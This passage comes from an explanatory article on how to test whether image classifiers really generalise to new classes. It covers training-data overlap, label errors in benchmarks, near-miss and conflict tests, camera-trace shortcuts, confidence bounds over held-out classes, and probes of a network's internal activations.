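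Researchers had often cited CLIP's success on sketches as evidence that it generalises to unfamiliar data. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1% of the pictures in a standard sketch test had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no similar picture in its training data.

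They then removed the close matches by deleting every LAION picture that was more similar to a test sketch than the nearest ImageNet training picture was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

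But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that deleting the pictures most like the test sketches still left more than ten million sketches, paintings and other renditions, at least 6% of the most heavily pruned collection. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to assemble 57 million natural images.

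| Training data, 57 million pictures in each case | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained no renditions. The ratio stayed near 0.4 for most rendition tests, whether the training set had 4 million pictures or 57 million, so larger training sets probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

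The researchers set this filter so that about 98% of the pictures it accepted were natural, which could still leave about a million that were not. The true accuracy without any renditions may therefore be even lower.

Deleting copies of the test photographs from the vessel classifier's training data would be like the 2023 experiment. To make goblets new to the classifier, its makers would have to delete every image containing a goblet, including wedding pictures with one in the background. They would also have to check each part of the model separately. In the zebra experiment in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, for example, only the joint training lacked the concept.

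### Checking a finished model

Few people can afford to retrain a large model, so researchers also look for signs that a model has already been trained on a test. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) tried four methods on models that answer questions about medical images. Two of the methods look for answers that are suspiciously easy for a model. Both also flagged BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that could hardly have been trained on the medical tests, so Xu and colleagues judge these two methods unreliable on their own.

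Another method compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in a shuffled order. The published order should be no more probable if the model has never seen the benchmark. On one public benchmark, all five medical and general models favoured the published order and BLIP-2 didn't, which is fairly good evidence that the five had seen it. On a different benchmark, BLIP-2 also favoured the published order, apparently because the file grouped related questions together.

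The remaining method looked for close matches between test pictures and 1.85 million figures from medical papers. It flagged 19.8% of the pictures in one benchmark using one measure of similarity, and 4.2% using a stricter one. Xu and colleagues inspected the 20 pictures flagged most strictly and found that their matches were scans of the same kind, taken from the same angle, but of different patients. At most one might have been a real duplicate.

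All four methods look for particular test items, so a clean result can't show that a class is new. A model may have been trained on thousands of goblets but none of the ones in the test.

Renaming the classes prevents a model from succeeding by recalling their names, but it doesn't make the classes visually new. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers give a model a prompt containing labelled example pictures, with every class name replaced by an arbitrary label. The model can beat chance only by learning these labels from the prompt, but it can still use what it learned in training about how goblets, for example, look.

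Testers can also use things that did not exist when the developers collected the training data. Ogata and colleagues tried this with photographs of newly described species, but people may have photographed a beetle for decades before anyone described it as a species. The first pictures of the thing must have appeared after the training cutoff of every component of the model. Even then, a goblet designed last week belongs to a familiar class, and a new beetle may look much like many known ones.

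### Receipts that counted as budgets

Sometimes the people running a test don't know what the training labels include. RVL-CDIP, a standard benchmark for classifying documents, contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as "letter", "budget" and "resume". To test whether classifiers could flag unfamiliar documents, researchers needed pages outside those categories. One group used receipts, among other things, and another used business cards.

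Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages in the dataset and found that "budget" includes receipts and "resume" includes business cards. A classifier that confidently labelled a receipt "budget" was therefore applying what it had learned, but the test counted this as a failure to recognise a new class. The researchers who ran the test couldn't have known this, because RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of its categories.

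The audit also found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, so deleting a label to create an unseen class can leave examples of that class in the training set. One of the groups deleted the labels for letters and three other categories, and any letters filed under the wrong label would have stayed in.

The ordinary test pages were not all new either, since about 35.2% of them had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels and retrained the models, accuracy was 0.9 to 3.1 points lower on pages without a detected duplicate than on all pages. The pages without a detected duplicate don't seem to be harder in themselves, because image classifiers that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did about as well on them as on all pages. In 22 of 34 papers that reported results on the benchmark, the models had also been pretrained on the archive the benchmark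 came from, or on data derived from that archive.

Many pages carried lawyers' identification codes that hinted at their category. The codes appeared on 92% of a sample, and a program that used only the codes chose the right category 69% of the time. Documents from elsewhere don't have these codes. When Larson and Leach tested models on more recent documents from familiar categories, those that used only the page image lost up to 28 points, while those that used the text lost 3 or 4.

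### Leaving out one element at a time

In materials science, researchers can tell exactly which classes are missing from the training data, because a chemical formula lists every element in a material. Li, Rubungo and colleagues used this to run more than 700 tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024). In each test, they removed every material with a particular property from the training data, then tested on the removed materials. Those materials might all contain a certain element, contain any element from one row or column of the periodic table, or share a type of crystal symmetry.

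The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy that a material takes in or gives out when it forms from its elements. Li and colleagues used three databases, the largest with about a million entries, and five kinds of model. These ranged from decision trees to ALIGNN, a graph network that represents a crystal as atoms joined by bonds. They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

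where *y* is the true energy of a material, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average true energy in the test. A perfect model scores 1. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative score.

When one element was left out of a database of 146,000 materials, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests. Boosted trees, a much simpler method that adds up many small decision trees, did so in 68%. On an ordinary random split, ALIGNN scored 0.996 and boosted trees scored 0.979. A model trained without any compounds of a given metal could thus usually predict the energies of that metal's compounds very well. Prediction was harder when a whole row of the periodic table was left out, but ALIGNN still scored between 0.95 and 0.97 for the fourth, fifth and sixth rows.

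The models failed mainly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, which affect energy in ways the models didn't learn from the other elements. The scores for hydrogen and fluorine were negative. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds but could still rank them fairly well, since its predictions had correlations with the true values of about 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen. Li and colleagues trained another model to predict the errors of the boosted trees, and found that the errors depended mostly on the materials' chemical composition, not their structure.

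Leaving out one type of symmetry hardly tested whether ALIGNN could generalise to a new class. The model scored above 0.95 on every left-out space group, the finest division of crystals by symmetry. A slight distortion can move a crystal from one group to another, so removing all the cubic crystals from the training data still leaves many that are almost cubic.

How a model represents an element also mattered. ALIGNN and the trees describe an atom by attributes such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, so an unseen element is a new combination of familiar attributes. A language model given text descriptions of the crystals did well on the random split but was the worst in most of the element tests. Li and colleagues suggest that the model represented each element's symbol as an unrelated word. With good attributes, a small dataset can be enough. Boosted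 trees trained on about 1,200 materials made from six neighbouring metals scored between 0.87 and 0.93 with one of the metals left out, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

### Inside or outside the familiar region

Li and colleagues explain why some elements were easy and others hard by distinguishing two senses of out-of-distribution (OOD). A test set is statistically OOD if some attribute is distributed differently than in training, which is true of every test that leaves something out of training. It is representationally OOD if its materials also lie outside the region that the training materials occupy in the model's internal representation.

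They measured this by taking the list of numbers with which a model represents each material and compressing it to a point on a two-dimensional map. They then estimated how densely the training materials surround each test material *x*:

density(*x*) = (1/*n*) · Σ *K*(*x* − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>).

*K* is a bell-shaped function centred on each of the *n* training points *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, so the density is high where many training materials are nearby. Li and colleagues counted a test material as covered if the density at its position was above 0.001.

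| Left out of training | Share of test materials covered |
|---|---|
| Fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

The map also separated good predictions from bad ones within a single test. ALIGNN scored above 0.9 on the few oxygen compounds that were covered, and close to 0 on the rest. Magnesium was an easy element overall, but ALIGNN did much worse on the 24% of its compounds that were not covered. A held-out class is therefore rarely all covered or all uncovered by the training data. If the class is wine glasses, for example, tall stemless ones may be close to the tumblers in the training set, while shallow champagne coupes are far from everything in it.

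The average error tended to fall as density rose, but density was only a rough guide to single predictions. A two-dimensional map also loses information, and someone has to choose the cut-off. A more serious problem for classifiers is that the representation comes from the model being tested. A vessel classifier that had learned the handle rule might place a wine glass among the plates and bowls, because none of them has a handle. The wine glass would then count as well covered, but the model would still misclassify it. Good coverage makes a right answer more likely only if the representation keeps the differences that the intended rule depends on.

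### Why more data barely helped

As its training set grew, ALIGNN's error fell steadily on the ordinary test but often didn't on the hard tests. When fluorine was left out of training, increasing the training set from 100 materials to 100,000 made predictions for fluorine compounds worse. When hydrogen was left out of the largest database, an increase from 10,000 materials to a million multiplied the error on hydrogen compounds by about five. Longer training had similar effects. The boosted trees' error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while their error on familiar materials kept falling.

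None of the extra materials contained the missing element, so they could only improve the model's fit to the other elements. With 1% of the data, the model's errors for hydrogen compounds were centred near zero. As the training set grew, the model fitted compounds without hydrogen more closely, and its predictions for hydrogen compounds drifted upwards. Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training region, but they leave the root cause open. They had tuned the models for ordinary accuracy, so different settings might have reduced the drift.

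More data helped when the held-out materials were well covered by the training data. An earlier study trained models on materials with up to four elements and presented their success on materials with five or more as an ability that emerges with scale. Li and colleagues found that the error fell steadily, with no sudden improvement. ALIGNN's error was lower on these supposedly harder materials than on the ordinary test.

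## Which tests tell the intended rule from a spurious one?

A test can distinguish the intended rule from a spurious one only if it contains items on which the two rules give different answers. Photographs of a held-out class may include few such items, so a model can do well on a class it was never trained on and still be using the spurious rule.

In an invented example, testers show 100 photographs of wine glasses to two models trained on mugs, and each model accepts 90 of them as drinking vessels. The testers then show both models 100 photographs of vases and candlesticks.

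| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glasses accepted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Vases and candlesticks accepted | 85 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.5% | 90% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vessels a model accepts and the share of other objects it rejects. Model A's is (90% + 15%) / 2, or 52.5%, compared with 50% for a model that accepts every picture. Model A may have learned "is taller than it is wide", which separates mugs from plates and bowls but also accepts wine glasses, vases and candlesticks. Accuracy on wine glasses alone can't distinguish model A from model B. Ordinary accuracy can also hide the difference if most test items are vessels. With 900 wine glasses and 100 vases and candlesticks, model A would get 82.5% of the answers right at the same error rates.

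### Near-miss negatives

The vases and candlesticks are near-miss negatives, items that resemble the target class but don't belong to it. They reveal rules that are too broad. Testers can choose them by listing the visible features that wine glasses share with the training mugs or with one another, then finding other objects with those features. A vase is hollow and open at the top, a candlestick has a stem, and a pencil pot is about the size and shape of a mug. More plates would add little, because the model has already trained on plates.

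A good result on near misses can mislead. If every vase in the test holds flowers, a model may be rejecting the vases because of the flowers, and might accept them empty. An average can also hide a failure. If the 100 negatives were 50 vases and 50 candlesticks, and all ten of model B's errors were on vases, it would have accepted a fifth of the vases. A model that rejects everything unfamiliar also gets a perfect score on near misses, so near misses are informative only when the test also includes wine glasses.

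A bad result can mislead if it comes from containers that people disagree about. Testers can ask several people who haven't seen the model's answers to label each container, then pass or fail the model only on the clear cases.

### Conflict tests

Near misses test whether a rule is too broad, whatever the rule is. A conflict test checks for a particular shortcut by using items on which the intended rule and the suspected shortcut give different answers. To test for the handle rule, testers need two kinds of item.

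| Item | Intended rule | Handle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mug without a handle | Drinking vessel | Not a drinking vessel |
| Vase with a handle | Not a drinking vessel | Drinking vessel |

A glazed mug that has lost its handle tests whether the model accepts only objects with handles, and a glass vase with a handle tests whether it accepts any object with one. A model that accepts anything with a handle or a glazed surface would correctly accept the mug but wrongly accept the vase.

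Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, apply the same ideas of necessity and sufficiency to parts of a model's internal representation. To test necessity, they replace one part with a substitute drawn from other pictures and measure how often the model's answer is still right. To test sufficiency, they keep that part, replace everything else, and measure how often the answer is wrong. If both figures are low, the model's right answers depend on that part.

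A model may also fail a conflict test because the item looks unlike its training examples. A mug with its handle snapped off has visible damage, and few training photographs show broken crockery. Testers can check for this with a mug that has similar damage but still has its handle. If the model rejects that mug too, the missing handle may not be why it rejected the first.

The best-known conflict test, which used pictures combining one object's shape with another's texture, had this kind of problem. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, but they noted that many of the combined pictures were hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues later measured how consistently people identified the two cues, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures.

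Limiting the possible answers exaggerated how well the networks recognised these pictures. When Kim and colleagues allowed only the categories in the test, convolutional networks named the shape 20% of the time and the texture 30%, compared with 4% and 21% when all their labels were available. A network whose first guess is "rabbit" and second guess is "cat" gets credit for recognising a cat if "rabbit" isn't an option. For the vessel classifier, these problems suggest checking that people can clearly see both the vase and its handle, and giving the model the same labels it will have in use.

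### Changing one feature at a time

Real handled vases differ from mugs in many ways besides their purpose. Testers can get a cleaner comparison by editing photographs of mugs to remove only the handle. If the model accepts 95% of the original photographs and 40% of the edited ones, the edit caused the drop of 55 percentage points.

That doesn't prove the handle caused it, because an edit usually changes more than its target. Burgert and colleagues measured these side effects on 800 ImageNet pictures, using standard measures of fine surface detail and edges. The table shows how much of each remained after four edits. The bilateral filter is a kind of smoothing designed to preserve edges.

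| Edit | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Box blur | 19% | 36% |
| Shuffling the pieces of a 6 by 6 grid | 100% | 18% |

Box blur removes the most texture, but it also removes nearly two-thirds of the shape. A network that fails on blurred pictures could be relying on either texture or shape. The bilateral filter is a fairer test of texture, but it leaves half the texture in place, so a network that still succeeds may be using the remaining texture.

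The edit must also change a meaningful feature. Cheng and Li point out that changing individual pixels seldom does this, since no single pixel represents "has a handle". Testers need to remove the whole handle and fill in the wall behind it. As a control, they can use the same program to repaint a patch of wall beside the mug, leaving the handle intact. If the model's answer still changes, the repainting itself is affecting it.

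### SpuriVerse and its 124 misleading patterns

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used generated pictures with and without a misleading cue to build a benchmark for vision-language models. They found the cues by starting from a model's mistakes:

1. They took 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and collected the 11,225 that GPT-4o answered wrongly.
2. GPT-4o, and then human reviewers, picked out the errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. This left 194.
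3. For each of these, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, keeping the right answer the same. For a question about the weather, for example, both sets might show a sunny day, but only one would include an umbrella.
4. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue than without it.

Each of the 124 remaining questions represents a different pattern, such as assuming that a person with ski poles is skiing when the person is walking. For each question, the benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the original picture and the ten generated pictures with the cue. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on it, including these five.

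| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original pictures. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores are also low partly because the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o was therefore bound to do badly, and models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes.

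The generated pictures are less affected by that choice, but their comparison with ordinary questions is still uneven because the ordinary questions were a random sample from the source benchmarks, not the same scenes without the cue. The gap therefore combines the effect of the cue with other differences in difficulty. Some of the 124 patterns may also be due to chance. If three models were each right half the time with or without a cue, and their errors were independent, a question would have about a 35% chance of passing the fourth step.

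When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points. GPT-4o could therefore often find the right answer in the picture but didn't use it by default.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the patterns and tested them on the others.

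| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen patterns | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen patterns | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original pictures with misleading cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

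Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues and attending to the whole scene. They suggest that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts to answer them. But the models could instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, since it was wrong in every training question with a misleading cue. This habit would help with new patterns and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the cue would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model that merely avoids the obvious answer should do badly on them.

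SpuriVerse also contains a shortcut. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that more than 60% of the benchmark's correct answers are option B. When they shuffled the options, a Qwen model's score fell from 43.4% to 37.5%. A Llama model scored just under 40% either way. After they fine-tuned it on 641 questions from other datasets, it scored 50.2% with the original order and 40.2% with the shuffled one, so nearly all of its apparent improvement came from the position of the answers.

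Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on SpuriVerse itself, which gave those models even more opportunity to learn to favour B. Neither study measured how much favouring B affected the scores. It can't fully explain them, since always choosing B would score a little over 60% and the best fine-tuned models reached about 80%. The vessel classifier's testers should check for the same kind of flaw, for example by making sure that the vases don't all come last and that the model can't read their file names.

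### Matching backgrounds and cameras

Suppose the testers take their photos of wine glasses from restaurant reviews and their photos of vases from a shop's catalogue. A model could then separate the two by the catalogue's white background and get a high balanced accuracy without using any features of the objects. The testers can prevent this by photographing every wine glass and every vase in the same places, so that a model that uses only the background scores 50%.

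Even in a test with matched backgrounds, the average score can hide a partial dependence on the background. If a model accepts 99% of the wine glasses on the kitchen counter and 71% of those on the lawn, its average is 85%. Testers should therefore report results for each combination of object and background separately.

Photographs also carry traces, usually invisible to people, of the camera that took them and the software that saved them. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 networks that turn pictures into embeddings. They covered 95% of each picture, enough to make the object unrecognisable, and trained a linear probe to predict from the embedding which of nine manufacturers made the camera. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The probe was right more than 20% of the time for every network trained on captioned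 pictures, as CLIP is, and more than 30% for some of them. When given whole pictures, one version of CLIP tended to group photographs by whether they were taken with a smartphone or another type of camera. On average, 70% of the ten pictures it treated as most similar to a given photograph were taken with the same type of camera.

A network could carry this information without using it to recognise objects. To find out, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The network gets one photograph and has to find its partner among pictures of other things. Those other pictures come either from the same type of camera as the first photograph or from the other type. The effect of the camera is

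|*R*<sub>same</sub> − *R*<sub>different</sub>|,

where each *R* is the share of searches in which the network's first choice is the right partner. The score is zero if the camera makes no difference.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of this sensitivity and found that people photograph different subjects in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web pictures, for example, photographs of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network can therefore use traces of the lens as a clue to the subject.

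To test whether such links cause the sensitivity, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training pictures with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied the share of the class's pictures that received it, giving the rest random settings. The stronger the link, the more a picture's compression influenced how a ResNet-50 classified it. Strong links made the network less accurate on the original test pictures but more accurate on test pictures with the same link between class and compression. The network would therefore have scored higher by using the shortcut if the test set had been prepared the same way as the training set.

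The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, neither of which the researchers had linked to the classes, so they seem to have learned to use faint traces in general. In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. Camera settings again interfered most with recognition in the networks trained on the set that linked settings and subjects most closely.

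In ordinary training the effect is small. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, the camera score was 3.5 percentage points. Randomly changing colours, blurring pictures and removing colour during training reduced it to 1.6 points, while accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%. But the links between camera and class in ImageNet are weak. If the makers of the vessel classifier photograph all their mugs with one phone and download all their plates from a website, the link is perfect. Using the same phone in 50 different kitchens wouldn't break it. As Cheng and Li note, a feature can stay the same across all the training settings only because of how people collected the pictures.

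Generated pictures also contain these traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures from an image generator, all saved with the same settings, and the networks still learned to detect compression and resizing. The generator had apparently reproduced traces from its own training photographs. A test that compares real mugs with mugs whose handles a generator has removed might therefore measure sensitivity to the generator. This is another reason to repaint part of the unedited pictures too.

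### Training the model more than once

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained with different random seeds can do equally well on familiar pictures but differ on unfamiliar ones. Developers can therefore train several copies of the vessel classifier and give them all the same near misses and conflict tests. Suppose five copies each accept about 90% of the wine glasses, but accept 8%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 70% of the vases. The average, about 22%, is not close to the rate for any copy. The spread shows that the training data did not determine which rule the model learned, so the developers need to test the particular copy they plan to release. Agreement between the copies would be less informative, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

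Yang and colleagues averaged their fine-tuning results over five seeds, but each seed also changed which patterns they held out. Llama averaged 80.0% on unseen patterns, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. That variation could come from randomness in training or from some patterns being harder than others. Keeping the held-out patterns fixed while changing the seed would separate the two.

### Counting classes instead of photographs

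For a claim about new classes in general, the sample size is the number of held-out classes, not the number of images. Testing a model on photographs of 10,000 different wine glasses can measure its accuracy on wine glasses to within about a percentage point, but that is only one new class, and the model might still fail on tankards or drinking horns. Su and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses could be almost 0% for one superclass and almost 100% for another.

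Suppose the testers decide in advance what counts as passing, such as a balanced accuracy of at least 80% against near misses. Let *p* be the share of all the classes on some long list that the model would pass. If the testers choose *k* classes from the list at random, the probability that the model passes all of them is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. The smallest value of *p* that remains plausible, by the usual 5% standard, is the one for which this probability is exactly 0.05:

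*p* = 0.05<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

Statisticians call this the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound.

| Held-out classes, all passed | Lower bound on the share the model would pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A model that passes on wine glasses alone might therefore fail on up to 95% of other classes. A model that passes on all ten classes tested might still fail on up to 26% of others, and one that passes on nine of the ten might fail on up to 39%. Testing a model on twenty photographs of each of 59 kinds of vessel is much more informative about new classes than testing it on 1,180 photographs of wine glasses.

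The formula assumes that the testers chose the classes at random, and it applies only to the list they chose from. If they test wine glasses, goblets, champagne flutes and brandy snifters because those came to mind, all four are stemmed glasses and may provide little more evidence than one class would. The classes in BREEDS meet the assumption better, since Santurkar and colleagues split them at random, but they all come from ImageNet. The bound also fails if developers see the results, adjust the model and test it on the same classes again.

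### Shortcuts that nobody thought of

Conflict tests, edits and matched photographs can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. A careful team could remove the handles, use 50 kitchens and match every background without considering JPEG compression. If all the vessels in training and testing had the same compression and no other objects did, a model could pass every test by detecting that compression.

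Testers can catch a shortcut without first identifying it if they draw the classes, near misses, rooms and cameras at random from the conditions in which people will use the classifier. Any shortcut that often gives wrong answers in those conditions will then cause errors in the test, and one that never does is harmless there. This method works well for frequent errors in known conditions. It doesn't cover later changes in conditions, such as a new model of phone, and it is weak at detecting rare errors. If a shortcut causes a mistake in one photograph out of 1,000, a test with 300 photographs has about a 74% chance of missing it.

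Testers can also discover shortcuts they hadn't suspected from the errors that do turn up, as Yang and colleagues did. Programs can help with the search. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for unexpected associations by comparing captions of a model's top-ranked pictures with captions of the whole collection. It can find only what the captions mention, so it would probably miss a shortcut based on JPEG settings.

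## Can looking inside the model settle the question?

Looking inside a model can help explain its answers, but so far it can't settle whether the model will treat a new class correctly. Its main attraction is that it might reveal a shortcut before anyone thinks to test for it. For example, someone examining the vessel classifier's activations (the numbers its units produce as they process a picture) might notice that some units responded to JPEG compression and strongly affected the answer.

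Activations might also show whether a network can tell a new class from others, even if it has no label for that class.

### Do unseen classes separate inside the network?

In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) fine-tuned six pretrained image networks on 15 classes. They then ran pictures of five other classes through the networks and recorded each layer's activations. If a layer's activations are similar for all goblets and different for vases, the network has some basis for telling the two apart.

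To measure this, a program sorts the pictures into groups using only the similarity of their activations, without any labels. The researchers then compare the groups with the true classes. The score is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. In an earlier version of the work, Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, used a standard measure called normalised mutual information:

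score = 2 · *I*(groups, classes) / (*H*(groups) + *H*(classes)).

*H* is the uncertainty about which group or class a picture belongs to, and *I* is how much knowing the group reduces the uncertainty about the class. The scale is stricter than accuracy. Suppose there are 100 goblets and 100 vases. If one group contains 90 goblets and 10 vases, and the other contains the rest, the score is 0.53. If the first group instead contains 75 goblets and 25 vases, the score is 0.19.

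Here are Dyballa and colleagues' results for two of the networks, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and a related design called Swin.

| | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 15 trained classes | 97% | 95% |
| Clustering score, trained classes | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Clustering score, unseen classes | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe on unseen classes | 90% | 67% |

The two networks were almost equally accurate on the classes they were trained on, but ViT separated the unseen classes much better. Gerritz and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with Chinese calligraphy, where each class was a calligrapher. All seven networks reached at least 95% accuracy on the 15 calligraphers they were trained on, but their clustering scores on five unseen calligraphers ranged from 0.62 to 0.79. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy kept rising, but the score for unseen calligraphers sometimes levelled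 off or fell. In four of the seven networks, a middle layer separated the unseen calligraphers best.

### Why the probe did so much better

According to the clustering score, Swin could barely separate the unseen classes. But a linear probe on its activations was right 67% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five classes.

The main reason is probably that the probe had labels. Dyballa and colleagues trained it on 500 labelled pictures of the unseen classes and tested it on another 360. A probe learns from the labels which differences separate the classes, while a clustering program groups pictures by their largest differences. If photographs of goblets and vases differ mostly in their backgrounds, the program may sort them by background. A probe can instead give most of its weight to the few units that respond to a stem.

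The shape of the groups also matters, because the clustering method that Gerritz and colleagues used works best when each class forms a compact, rounded cloud of points. They note that it penalises classes that are separable but more evenly spread out. A probe could easily divide two long, thin clouds lying side by side, even though the clustering method could easily miss them.

The probe is scored by accuracy and the clustering by mutual information, which explains only some of the gap. If the probe's errors were spread evenly over five equally common classes, 90% accuracy would correspond to a mutual-information score of about 0.71, and 67% to about 0.32. Both are still well above the clustering scores.

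The probe result agrees with BREEDS, where retraining only the last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Ketha and Ramaswamy, in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that a network's layers can contain the information needed to generalise much better than its answers suggest.

For the vessel classifier, a good probe score would mean that a few hundred labelled goblets might be enough to add a "goblet" label. Neither the probe score nor the clustering score can show that the existing "drinking vessel" label already covers goblets, because goblets could form a tight, well-separated group that the classifier puts on the wrong side of its boundary, next to the candlesticks.

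### Were the test flowers new?

The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so a class missing from fine-tuning could still have appeared in pretraining. ImageNet-1k, the standard version with a thousand classes, includes "daisy" and "yellow lady's slipper", according to the class list on Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* page. Dyballa and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that it contains no flower species.

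Gerritz and colleagues made the narrower claim that sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses were not in ImageNet-1k, and chose them as unseen classes for that reason. But ImageNet-1k includes yellow lady's slipper, which is an orchid, so the networks had trained on at least one kind of orchid.

The overlap should make the flowers easier to separate, so it could help explain a high score but not a low one. According to Hugging Face's *Vision Transformer (base-sized model)* page, a widely used version of ViT was pretrained on 21,843 ImageNet classes before training on the standard thousand. Dyballa and colleagues don't name the version they used. If it was this one, ViT may have trained on more of the test flowers than Swin did, which could account for part of ViT's lead.

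### Searching the activations for shortcuts

Probes test for information chosen in advance, such as the class or the presence of a handle. Concept discovery methods look for whatever patterns a model uses, which people then have to interpret.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search for shortcuts in a finished classifier without retraining it. They need a set of pictures with ordinary class labels, but nobody has to label the backgrounds or other suspected cues. For a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, the method works like this:

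1. Collect the pictures that the classifier labels "waterbird", cut them into patches, and record each patch's activations in a late layer.
2. Find a small set of patterns that can be added together to approximate all of those activations. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and the patches that activate it most show what it might represent, such as open water.
3. Take the pictures that the classifier got wrong, and calculate how their activations would have to change to make the right answer more likely.
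4. Check which concepts this correction switches on or off.

The reasoning is that a waterbird the classifier missed usually still looks like a waterbird. If the correction adds "open water", the classifier was probably relying on water. For a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, the correction should remove it. A concept's score is

*S* = ½ · (*E*<sub>missed</sub> + *E*<sub>false</sub>),

where *E*<sub>missed</sub> is the share of missed waterbirds for which the correction switches the concept on, minus the share for which it switches it off. *E*<sub>false</sub> is the reverse for landbirds labelled as waterbirds. If the correction adds open water to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the false ones, with no changes in the other direction, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat anything above 0.55 as a probable shortcut.

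On the bird pictures, the concepts above this threshold were mostly background. The researchers then removed the suspected concepts from the activations and ran the classifier again. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random.

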